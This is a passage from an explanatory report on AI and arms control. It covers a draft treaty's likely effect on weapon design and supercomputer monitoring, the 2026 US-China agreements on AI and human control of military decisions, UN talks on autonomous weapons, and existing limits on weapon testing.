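For weapon design, the draft would mainly keep D from falling further. Laboratories could continue using existing AI models, and the small networks that approximate warhead simulations would probably be far below the thresholds. The treaty could have a larger effect if it prevented future models that would let designers manage with fewer tests, and so helped preserve the conditions under which a test quota works.

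Any nuclear power would find the monitoring difficult to accept. The draft would place every supercomputer under some form of international monitoring, including the machines that simulate American warheads. It allows less physical access at sensitive sites, but China would still need enough evidence that the laboratories were not training forbidden models. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not exist.

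### What governments have agreed

The United States and China discussed AI twice in the autumn of 2026. When Xi Jinping visited the White House in September, he called for safeguards, while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). The two governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with an exchange due by November, and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. Lonergan thinks these measures would not restrain innovation in either country. They include no verification or enforcement, so she classes them as confidence-building measures rather than arms control.

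Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should be involved in military decisions made with AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). By late November neither government had explained how this would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). Even a strict version of the rule would apply only to decisions about using weapons, so a laboratory could still let AI design a missile and test it as often as it wanted.

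In wider talks at the United Nations in November, governments made no firm commitment on autonomous weapons and agreed only to keep talking. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak result to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia. The agreement leaves open whether any future rules would be legally binding.

None of these reported outcomes includes a limit on weapon tests. The main restraints on testing are still the CTBT, the national moratoria on nuclear explosions, and the pledge against destructive ASAT tests. They apply equally to weapons that AI helped design, although governments did not write them with AI in mind. Extending them to other tests would also spare governments from having to agree on a definition of AI.
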